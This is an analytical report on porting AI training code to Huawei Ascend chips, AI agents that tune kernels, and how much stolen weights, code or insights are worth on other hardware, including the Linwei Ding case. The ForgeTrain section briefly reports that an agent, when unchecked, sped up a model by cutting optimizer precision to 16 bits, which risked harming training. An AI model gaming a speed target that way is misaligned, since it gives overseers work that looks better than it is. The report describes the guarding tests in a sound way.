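**Libraries with the same interface** let training code use the same function calls on different chips. If the code calls a library to multiply two FP8 matrices, an engineer can install the Ascend version of the library and leave the call unchanged. Someone still has to write the Ascend kernel, but every user of the library can share it.

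### DeepSeek's release for Ascend

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published Ascend versions of much of the low-level software it had already released for Nvidia chips. Huawei's engineers helped develop the Ascend versions.

| Component | Purpose | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Matrix multiplication in BF16, FP8 and FP4 | New code repository |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Sending tokens to experts and combining the results | New code repository |
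| TileLang | Writing kernels | Built-in support for the Ascend 950 |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention | Ascend support added |
| TileKernels | Vector arithmetic and moving data | Ascend support added |
| DeepSelect | Selecting entries from data | Ascend support added |

According to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*, DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the CUDA version's Python package name and form of function calls, and DeepEP-Ascend follows the CUDA version's public buffer interfaces. The code below those interfaces is written for Ascend's own instructions and data layouts. Both libraries run on CANN, so a recipient still depends on Huawei's compiler and drivers.

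TileLang matters most for kernels that no library provides. DeepSeek says it used TileLang for most of the kernels that trained its V4 models, and that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast counterpart on Ascend, according to the announcement reproduced in detail in 杨 (2026), *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* ("DeepSeek open-sources basic components for Huawei Ascend"). This would show that the kernels are portable only if the counterparts were compiled from the same source code, and engineers may instead have written separate versions by hand.

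The hardware requirements exclude many potential users. DeepGEMM-Ascend needs an Ascend 950 and CANN 9.20. DeepEP-Ascend needs 950s connected through UBMEM, a feature of Huawei's interconnect. A recipient with 910Bs or 910Cs could study the code but not run either library.

Buyers of ordinary 950 systems may also see different results, because DeepSeek ran the benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that it says is not a public release. DeepSeek reports that BF16 matrix multiplication reached 99.8 per cent of the 950DT's theoretical speed under some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources AI infrastructure for Huawei Ascend").

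Even if outsiders confirm that figure, it would be weak evidence about whole training runs. In the Shenzhen team's profile of V4-Pro, matrix multiplication already kept the 910C's matrix cores more than 90 per cent busy, while communication and small operations wasted much of the time. If matrix multiplication takes 40 per cent of a run, raising its efficiency from 90 to 99.8 per cent shortens the run by only about 4 per cent. An outside test of a complete training step on production 950s would be much stronger evidence.

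There is some evidence of practical use. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* reports Huawei's claim that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash. Huawei has not said how much. DeepSeek and Huawei also tuned computation and communication together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s, which is large enough to show problems that would not appear on a single server.

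The release saves the most work for code that already calls DeepSeek's libraries, as some configurations of the open serving systems vLLM and SGLang do. A closed American laboratory's code may use private kernels with different interfaces. A recipient of that code would have to change the calls, and might have to rewrite kernels in TileLang, before the release helped.

### AI agents that write and tune kernels

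Agents don't need a shared interface because they can edit the code directly. Here, an agent is a language model that changes a program, compiles it, tests it, measures its speed and uses the results to choose its next change. The tests matter as much as the model, because an agent told only to make code faster may break it.

**TrainBridge** starts with a correct but slow port. It compares the original GPU program before and after PyTorch's compiler optimizes it to find work that the compiler removed or merged. Its agent then checks whether the same waste remains in the Ascend version and writes a fix suited to that chip. Afterwards it measures the Ascend program directly to find problems that the GPU comparison cannot show, such as slow communication.

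One operation in Modded-NanoGPT shifts half the entries in each attention head's key vectors by one token. On the GPU, the compiler removed a series of overlapping copies, but the Ascend port still made them. The agent rewrote the shift, which cut the time from 2.6 milliseconds to 0.5.

To test how much the GPU comparison helped, Chen and colleagues gave each method 12 hours on the fiftieth record. Averaged over three attempts, an ordinary coding agent cut the training time from 563 seconds to 419, and TrainBridge cut it to 283. In separate single runs, an agent guided only by measurements on Ascend reached about 334 seconds, and the GPU comparison alone reached 300 seconds after about four hours of tuning. Access to the original code and a few Nvidia chips appears to save tuning time, though one run per method is not much evidence.

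Given up to 18 hours for each of 27 records, TrainBridge made the first ports 1.95 times as fast on average. Their training times fell from four times those on the H100s to twice. Given eight hours for each of four other training jobs, it made them 1.7 times as fast on average, and their training times fell from 2.8 times those on the GPU to 1.5 times.

The 27 records are successive versions of one program, so they are not 27 independent tests. They do show how much of a long series of improvements carries over to another chip:

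| Version | Time for record 2 (s) | Time for record 50 (s) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,884 | 128 | 14.7× |
| Ascend, first port | 3,696 | 563 | 6.6× |
| Ascend, tuned port | 2,337 | 257 | 9.1× |

Competitors improved the training method as well as the kernels, and the table does not separate the gains from each. The tuned ports still kept much of the improvement, but the first ports lost more than half of it. As the GPU code became more specialized, straightforward ports fell further behind.

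The largest language model in TrainBridge's tests had only 0.6 billion weights, and no test used more than eight chips. For three of the four other jobs, the correctness check compared the tuned program's loss with the first Ascend port's, not the GPU original's, so it could have missed a mistake in the first port. The method also needs a GPU version with useful compiler output, so it would not apply directly to code written for TPUs.

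AuraKernel, the Shenzhen team's agent, tunes individual Ascend kernels that already give correct results. It first uses a mathematical model of the chip to choose block sizes. The chip can load, calculate and write at the same time, so a kernel takes about as long as the slowest of these steps. If loading takes 50 microseconds, calculating 40 and writing 20, the kernel takes about 50, and faster arithmetic would not help. The agent therefore chooses the block sizes that make the slowest step as short as possible. On ordinary matrix multiplication, this cut the time by 6.55 per cent before the agent changed any other code.

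The agent then explores a tree of possible changes. It returns to an earlier version when a path fails, and accepts a new kernel only if it passes the accuracy test and runs at least 2 per cent faster. The agent cannot edit the accuracy test or move calculations outside the timed part of the program. It also records which changes helped, for use on later kernels.

*SLAI T-Rex* reports an average speed-up of 2.06 times on 14 operations, and a maximum of 11.9 times. But large speed-ups on minor operations have little effect on a whole run. Even on the most time-consuming operation, the backward pass of sparse attention, the agent's best speed-up of 1.24 times saved only about 3 per cent of total computing time.

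*ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to build a new training framework for one model on one type of chip, without the options and layers that a general framework such as Megatron-LM needs for other models. The agent first has to reproduce an established framework's intermediate results bit for bit. It may then reorder calculations or merge operations for speed, as long as training quality stays the same.

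On Ascend 910s, the agent raised a 1-billion-weight model's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 40.2 per cent with Huawei's MindSpeed to 46.4 per cent, a relative gain of 15.5 per cent. It raised a 130-million-weight model's MFU from 23.0 per cent with PyTorch to 30.6 per cent, a relative gain of 33.2 per cent. On H100s, the relative gains over Megatron-LM were 4.7 to 17.7 per cent. For one H100 model, the agent took about ten hours to overtake Megatron-LM and another two to three days to reach its final speed.

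Nvidia and Ascend chips round and add numbers differently, so a recipient could not apply the exact-match stage directly between them. The recipient would need a trusted framework that already works on Ascend. ForgeTrain is therefore better evidence about speeding up a finished port than about making one.

Its correctness checks are longer than most. He and colleagues trained the 1-billion-weight model for 48,000 steps on 32 Ascend chips with each framework, and the final losses differed by only 0.0001. They conclude that the frameworks are interchangeable, but the model from the new framework scored 4.3 points lower on a mathematics test and 4.7 points lower on a reasoning test. It did better on four of the other six tests, so the differences may come from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating both runs with other random seeds would help settle this.

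Such checks are necessary because, without ForgeTrain's rules, the agent sped up one model by storing the optimizer's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which could have harmed training.

| Tool | Starting point on Ascend | Improvement | Largest model involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainBridge | An untuned port | 1.95× and 1.7× average speed | 0.6 billion weights |
| AuraKernel | Correct individual kernels | 2.06× average on 14 operations | 1.6 trillion weights |
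| ForgeTrain | An established framework | 15.5% and 33.2% higher MFU | 1 billion weights |

The percentages are not a fair way to rank the tools, because doubling the speed of an untuned port is easier than improving a mature framework by 15 per cent. None of the results includes a figure for the human labour involved, and specialists had to build the tests and the tools.

Much of the work also relied on American models. TrainBridge mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ForgeTrain mostly used Anthropic's Claude. But ForgeTrain used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to build the framework for its long 130-million-weight run, so losing access to American models would not necessarily stop this kind of work.

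### Whether each port makes the next one cheaper

Export controls forced companies that would otherwise have kept buying Nvidia chips to port to other chips, which took engineers' time and lost them speed. The controls also gave these companies a reason to build tools that others can reuse. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Huawei or other domestic chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed, according to a report by The Information that 雷峰网 cites. Once DeepSeek has published an Ascend kernel, another company with the right chips can start from it.

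The tools probably save the most time and labour for small models on one server, where an agent can now do in hours some of the tuning that would take an engineer weeks. The savings are much less certain for frontier training. The Shenzhen team nearly tripled MFU on V4-Pro, but most of that gain probably came from the parallelism plan, memory and coordination with ordinary processors. AuraKernel does not address these, and Chen and colleagues leave training across several servers to future work. DeepEP-Ascend reduces the work on expert communication, but a recipient still has to design and test the rest of the plan on a large cluster.

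Frequent software changes also offset some of the time and labour saved. The documentation for CATLASS, Huawei's library of templates for matrix kernels, ties most current builds to CANN 8.5.0 and the Ascend 950 examples to a test version of 9.0. TrainBridge and ForgeTrain both used 8.5.0, while DeepSeek's new matrix library needs 9.20. A company combining a port from early 2026 with DeepSeek's library might have to upgrade CANN, change its chips and repeat its correctness tests.

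A port to Ascend is also of little use to a company that uses another Chinese chip. Tom's Hardware reported that when DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in 2025, Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon each adapted their own software to run it. TileLang could eventually reduce this duplication, but the Ascend 950 is the only Chinese chip it officially supports. Versions for MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon come from separate projects. A recipient with both Huawei and Cambricon chips should therefore plan for two ports, even if they share some kernels.

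## What stolen code, ideas or weights would be worth on other chips

Suppose a developer with Ascend chips obtains material from an American laboratory that trains on Nvidia GPUs or TPUs. With model weights and their inference code, the developer might have the model answering questions within weeks. Hand-written TPU kernels, however, may never run on Ascend chips. An estimate of the loss has to account for the material, the chips, and how much of the laboratory's lead remains by the time the material works on those chips.

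### Five questions for an assessor

| Question | Answers that raise the value | Answers that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the recipient get? | Weights with inference code, or a short account of a method that works | Kernels and build files without the reasoning behind them |
| Which chips does the recipient have? | The source chip or a close relative | A different architecture that lacks the code's number formats |
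| What needs retuning or rewriting? | Settings and the parallelism plan | Kernels, communication routines and fault recovery |
| How long will that take? | Weeks, with the chipmaker's help | Many months, with few engineers who know the platform |
| Will the material still be ahead by then? | Nobody else has found the method | Open models or published papers have caught up |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because an early answer can make a later question easy. If the code comes from a cluster of H100s and the recipient has H200s, almost nothing needs rewriting and the assessor can go straight to the last question. But the list of the recipient's chips needs care, since licence records leave out smuggled and rented ones.

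Assessing each item separately also helps, because the contents of a single code repository can differ in how well they carry over. A repository might contain FP8 kernels, a script that filters training data, and a file of learning rates. For a recipient with 910Cs, the kernels would be useless as they stand, the script would work the same day, and the learning rates would need a short test.

### Weights as a capability, insights as an advantage

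*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, explains how stolen weights and stolen insights differ in value. Someone who holds a frontier model's weights can run the model or train it further without doing more research. An insight can't be run, but it can improve every model its holder trains afterwards.

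Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned the method before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made each of their later language models much more usable.

That advantage depends on what the recipient already has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A recipient without these could still pass the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to fill a particular gap. The value of an insight therefore varies more between recipients than the value of weights does.

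Two properties from the RAND framework correspond to the assessor's later questions. Transferability is how easily an insight moves to other model families, tasks or hardware. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which depends on how soon better methods replace it and how soon someone else discovers it. Shelf life can range from weeks to years.

RAND did not try to measure what any particular theft would cost. Its researchers drew on a literature search and on the judgements of 20 experts, mostly about threats and protective measures, so what they write about value is argument more than measurement. The ports in the earlier sections make it possible to be more specific about transferability, at least for one chip:

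| Insight | How much carries over to the Ascend 910C | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to filter training data | Nearly all | The work runs mostly on ordinary processors |
| A rule for choosing learning rates | Most | It depends on the model and batch more than on the chip |
| Sparse attention | Part | It saves arithmetic but needs difficult new kernels |
| Training in FP8 | Little | The chip has no FP8 circuits |
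| Sending each token to at most four servers | Little on CloudMatrix384 | Fast links already make expert traffic a minor cost |

The same table would look different for the Ascend 950, because that chip supports FP8. How well an insight transfers therefore depends on both the insight and the recipient, and it can change when the recipient buys new hardware.

### A threefold saving on slower code

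A slow port can offset some of the computation that a better algorithm saves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold saving each year, so a recipe that cuts computation threefold equals about a year of average progress.

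Imagine a recipient with 2,000 Ascend 910Cs whose own code runs at an MFU of 34.22 per cent, the figure the Shenzhen team reached after tuning. With its own recipe, its next model would take 3 × 10²⁴ useful operations. The stolen recipe would need only a third of that, but the stolen code runs at 11.67 per cent, the figure for the untuned open-source recipe on the same chip. The net effect is:

**speed-up = saving in computation × (MFU of the stolen code / MFU of the recipient's code)**

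This gives 3 × 11.67 / 34.22, or 1.02. The slow code cancels almost the whole gain.

| Approach | Useful operations | MFU | Chip-hours | Days on 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own recipe in own code | 3 × 10²⁴ | 34.22% | 3.25 million | 68 |
| Stolen recipe in an untuned port | 1 × 10²⁴ | 11.67% | 3.17 million | 66 |
| Stolen recipe rebuilt in own code | 1 × 10²⁴ | 34.22% | 1.08 million | 23 |
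| The same, with some loss of efficiency | 1 × 10²⁴ | 28% | 1.32 million | 28 |

Running the stolen code unchanged saves about a day and a half, while rebuilding the idea inside the recipient's own code saves 40 to 45 days. The last row is probably the more realistic of the two rebuilt versions, since a new method rarely suits old kernels perfectly. Even in that version, the run is about 2.5 times as fast as before. If the rebuilding took a month, the first model would still be ready 10 to 15 days early, and every later model of that size would save the full 40 to 45 days.

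The result depends on how good the recipient's own code is. If that code reached only 15 per cent, the untuned port would make training 2.3 times as fast, and the recipient could reasonably use it at once. A less experienced developer may therefore gain more from the stolen code itself. An experienced one mainly needs to know how the recipe works, and still ends up with the faster system.

### How long the lead lasts

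With the same eight-month halving time, a lead of m months reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2^(m/8). The third column multiplies this factor by 0.34, the ratio of the two MFUs in the example.

| Lead in algorithms | Saving if the recipient rebuilds everything | Speed-up in an untuned port |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 0.5× |
| 8 months | 2.0× | 0.7× |
| 12 months | 2.8× | 1.0× |
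| 24 months | 8.0× | 2.7× |

A value below 1.0 means the stolen code would slow the recipient down. On these assumptions, the original laboratory would have to be about a year ahead for its code to be worth running without tuning.

The lead also shrinks while engineers work on the port. Suppose the laboratory is 12 months ahead of the recipient and the port takes four months. If the recipient would have made average progress during those four months without the stolen material, only eight months' worth of it is still new when the port is ready, and the saving falls from 2.8 to 2.0 times. If the lead were only four months, none of the material would still be new by then.

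The best-known recent estimate of a lead comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at four months. This is only a proxy for how long a secret stays valuable, because it compares the abilities of released models, which also depend on how much computing power and data each developer used. Closed laboratories use new methods internally before they release a model, so their real lead could be longer. An individual insight may also stay secret for years while models improve, or appear in a paper the following week.

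The gap is easier to apply to weights. A recipient that copied a model on its release day and spent six weeks getting it to run would have about two and a half months before an open model could do the same work. Weights copied before release would stay ahead for longer. But a model's absolute abilities, such as finding serious security flaws in software, remain after a better model appears.

### Ten kilobytes of secrets

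Several of the most valuable insights are very short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how hard it is to steal. They say the attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, can be explained in a conversation.

Dean (2025) tries to put a number on this in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop. Dean ranks the information a laboratory produces in a month by usefulness and takes the top 10 kilobytes. A company's protection counts as robust if an attacker would get no more than one kilobyte of this. Copying a frontier model's weights means moving about two terabytes. Dean says the secrets need about a million times less data per month, but two terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte. On either ratio, limiting how much data leaves a building can help protect weights but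 does almost nothing to protect secrets.

Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 English words, or perhaps 250 lines of code. The CUDA matrix multiplication that 雷峰网 described, at more than 500 lines, would not fit. An explanation of a method, a table of settings, or a list of which experiments worked would fit, and these are also the parts of a laboratory's work that depend least on its chips. The material whose theft is hardest to prevent therefore often loses the least value on other hardware, although the recipient has to write all the code.

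Dean's threshold is a definition for a forecast, and no one has measured a real laboratory's output this way. The ranking would also depend on the reader's chips. A note on scheduling TPU memory might belong in the top 10 kilobytes for a rival with TPUs but be of no interest to a company with Ascends.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, arguing that secrets would soon matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large, and so more than export controls on chips. He estimated that the controls raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, while algorithms improved about threefold every year. He wrote that the United States was imposing the controls at great expense while giving away its improvements in algorithms.

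His comparison works for ideas that the recipient rebuilds, but it fails for code ported without tuning, as the threefold example shows. It also leaves out that advantages in chips and algorithms multiply. Suppose one side has 25 times the other's computing power, which is the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in McGuire's high case for 2026, and a tenfold advantage in algorithms. Its effective lead is then 250-fold. If the other side steals every algorithm, the lead falls to 25-fold, whereas getting equal chips but no algorithms would reduce it to tenfold.

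Secrets therefore matter more than chips under Aschenbrenner's threefold penalty for chips, but chips matter more if the gap is 25-fold. The 25-fold figure overstates the effect of the controls because it leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers own or rent. It also compares national production, and a single developer may have a much larger or smaller share.

Evidence since 2024 for his forecast is mixed. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default and to leak their main breakthroughs within one or two years. The gap between released models is only months. This is consistent with widespread leaks, but equally consistent with published research, independent discovery, and training on other companies' outputs, and public evidence cannot separate these causes.

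He was more cautious about weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the underlying recipe would not help China much, but that stealing the weights of an AI that could do AI research would help more. Models can already do some of that work, including writing and tuning kernels. A recipient could use a stolen model to port the code that came with it, though this helps only as far as the stolen model is better at porting than the models the recipient can already use.

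### Whether scarce chips make a theft less useful

A sceptic could argue that the chip controls already prevent most of the harm from theft. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2 on Ascend chips even with its own code and Huawei's help, and a thief would understand the code less well and might get less help. A four-month lead gives a 1.4-fold saving, and an untuned port can lose twice that. Even with a perfect port, the recipient would have the same small stock of chips, which on this view is too small to make use of the stolen code.

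Stolen low-level code loses much of its value on a different platform, because the recipient has to rewrite most of it. Stolen model designs may also become less useful as laboratories tailor them to particular machines, such as racks in which 72 chips share fast links. Such a design could be a poor choice for a recipient with eight chips per server.

Having different chips reduces the value of stolen ideas much less than that of stolen code, because an insight saves experiments as well as training time. Suppose a laboratory tests 40 changes to its training recipe, using 25,000 chip-hours on each and a million in total, and finds two that work. A recipient who learns which two they are can confirm them in 50,000 chip-hours. That would save 950,000 chip-hours, enough to keep 1,000 chips busy for about 40 days, whether or not any of the laboratory's code runs on the recipient's chips.

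A final training run can be a small part of a developer's spending. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for V3's final run, excluding earlier research and trial runs, while outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. That hardware also served other projects, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that working out what to train can cost far more than the final run.

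A company that cannot buy more chips has a greater need for efficiency, but a rival with more chips gains more in absolute terms from the same secret. A threefold saving would in effect give a company with 10,000 chips another 20,000, and a rival with 100,000 chips another 200,000. Some methods also help only in training runs too large for a small cluster.

A shortage of chips limits how widely stolen weights can be used far more than whether they can be used at all, so how much it protects against misuse depends on what the recipient wants to do with them. The shortage would badly constrain a company hoping to compete with the original laboratory's chatbot, but it would barely hinder a state that wants to run a few hundred copies to look for software vulnerabilities.

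A recipient can also store stolen files until it has better hardware. The sceptic's case assumes that the recipient's chips stay the same, but it may later gain access to Nvidia chips or buy Ascend 950s in place of 910Cs. Stolen material loses value in the meantime, so the option to wait matters most for weights with dangerous abilities and for insights that other developers are slow to find.

### Distillation avoids the hardware barrier

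Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. The recipient doesn't need the original laboratory's code or weights, only text, which is the same on every chip. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Developers also routinely distil their own models, for instance to pass a large model's reasoning on to a smaller one.

This takes so little training that a slow port hardly matters. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each make two billion tokens. For a model with 37 billion active weights, like DeepSeek-V3, one training pass over them takes about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations. On 910Cs that is 480 chip-hours at the tuned MFU and 1,410 at the untuned one. With 200 chips, the pass would take about two and a half hours tuned or seven hours untuned, and few companies would spend weeks of engineering to save about four and a half hours.

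Distillation copies a model's behaviour but not its training recipe, and it doesn't reveal how the original laboratory will build its next model. The student model learns only what the sampled answers show, and it still needs a good base, which its developer must pre-train or take from someone else. If the original model's design runs badly on an unusual chip such as Ascend, the developer can use its outputs, including outputs generated from stolen weights, to train a different model whose design suits the chip.

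### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of AI infrastructure secrets concerns Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software platform in its supercomputing data centres. His work included software that helped GPUs run machine learning efficiently. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) charges that he took more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023, and it sorts the trade secrets among them into seven categories. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the indictment's descriptions of those categories.

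| Subject | What the files contained | Likely use outside Google |
|---|---|---|
| TPU chip | Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications of its four main components | Ideas for a chip designer |
| TPU machines and systems | Documents on their design, performance and operation | Ideas for building servers and large clusters |
| TPU software | Design documents for managing TPUs, their communication and their division among jobs | Scheduling methods, which need new code |
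| GPU machines and systems | Documents on their design, performance and operation | A close fit for an owner of Nvidia GPUs |
| GPU software | Design documents for communication between GPUs and their division among jobs | A close fit for an owner of Nvidia GPUs |
| Network card, hardware | Specifications for a custom chip that moves data quickly across large networks | Useful to someone who can have a similar chip made |
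| Network card, software | Design documents for the networking software | Useful with a similar card |

The list contains no model weights, and most of it is design documents and specifications, not programs. Nobody could have run these files on an Ascend or an H800. They were valuable because they explained how to make thousands of chips work together, a problem that every large cluster has. They are therefore closer to insights than to code, and a recipient would have needed skilled engineers, a great many chips, and probably a year or more of development to use them.

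While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for managing AI clusters. In November 2023 he circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document also mentioned adapting the platform to conditions in China, which would have meant porting the design if the company had used Chinese chips.

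On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

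On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing his conviction.

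No public evidence shows that anyone built a working system from the files. The Department of Justice's account of the trial describes what Ding told investors and whom he meant to help, including two state-controlled entities with plans for an AI supercomputer and custom chips, but it describes no product that contained Google's designs. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used the secrets, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer's statement is weak evidence by itself, but the prosecution had good reason to present any proof of use it had.

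Two later statements fall short of such proof. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* says that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but not that the platform drew on Google's files. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other companies, on the ground that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets, but the theft alone would satisfy that wording.

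The case is therefore poor evidence about how well stolen material works on other chips. Ding was convicted of taking secrets, and the court did not have to decide what they would have been worth to a company without Google's hardware. The case does illustrate how stolen secrets can lose value over time. By December 2026 the charged files were more than three and a half years old. In that time, Google introduced new TPUs and Chinese companies built large clusters of their own, so details of particular machines have probably lost much of their value, though general lessons about running thousands of chips may have kept more.

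### What to protect first

A laboratory cannot give everything the strictest protection, because the strictest measures slow its own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security for insights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice and place little burden on the laboratory. The third adds formal sensitivity labels, divided networks and programmes against insider threats, and researchers begin to notice the constraints. The fourth and fifth would change how a laboratory works, with isolated facilities and limits on travel, and might require government help. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed about whether the benefits of the upper ones outweigh the drawbacks.

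Weights are the clearest candidate for strong protection because a recipient can use them immediately with only a few servers, and a laboratory can keep them in a few places. They can also reveal some of the methods behind them, which is one reason the RAND framework starts with weight security and adds protection for insights to it. The best unreleased model deserves more protection than an older one that an open model will soon match, unless the older model has abilities that stay dangerous.

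Going by the earlier questions, the insights most worth spending money to protect would be the few methods that work on any chip, save a lot of computation, and are unlikely to appear elsewhere soon, along with the experimental results that show they work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against guarding only a few obvious secrets, since valuable ideas are scattered through messages, documents and people's memories. Their main recommendation is to give each person only the information their work requires. Cheap measures like this should cover all unpublished research, and a ranking can help decide where to apply the expensive ones.

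How long a secret is worth protecting depends on how soon competitors are likely to discover it. A laboratory gains little from restricting its researchers for two years to protect a method that competitors will probably find within four months. An insight that outsiders can infer from a product's behaviour, such as having a model reason at length before answering, needs protection mainly until the product is released.

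Chip-specific kernels can be a lower priority for protection than code that works on any chip. But an adversary with the same chips can use them directly, and a laboratory cannot be sure which chips an adversary has. The code's comments, settings or structure may also reveal the method behind it, which a competent reader can rebuild without being able to run the code. A laboratory that trains on several kinds of chip has a further reason for care, because code built to move between platforms would also help a recipient move it to theirs.

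Documents about chip and cluster design, like the ones Ding took, contain neither a model nor a training recipe, so they are of little use to a recipient that only wants to train a model next month. But they might be worth more than a copy of the kernels to a country trying to build its own accelerators and connect them in large numbers. Their place on the list therefore depends on which adversary the laboratory expects.
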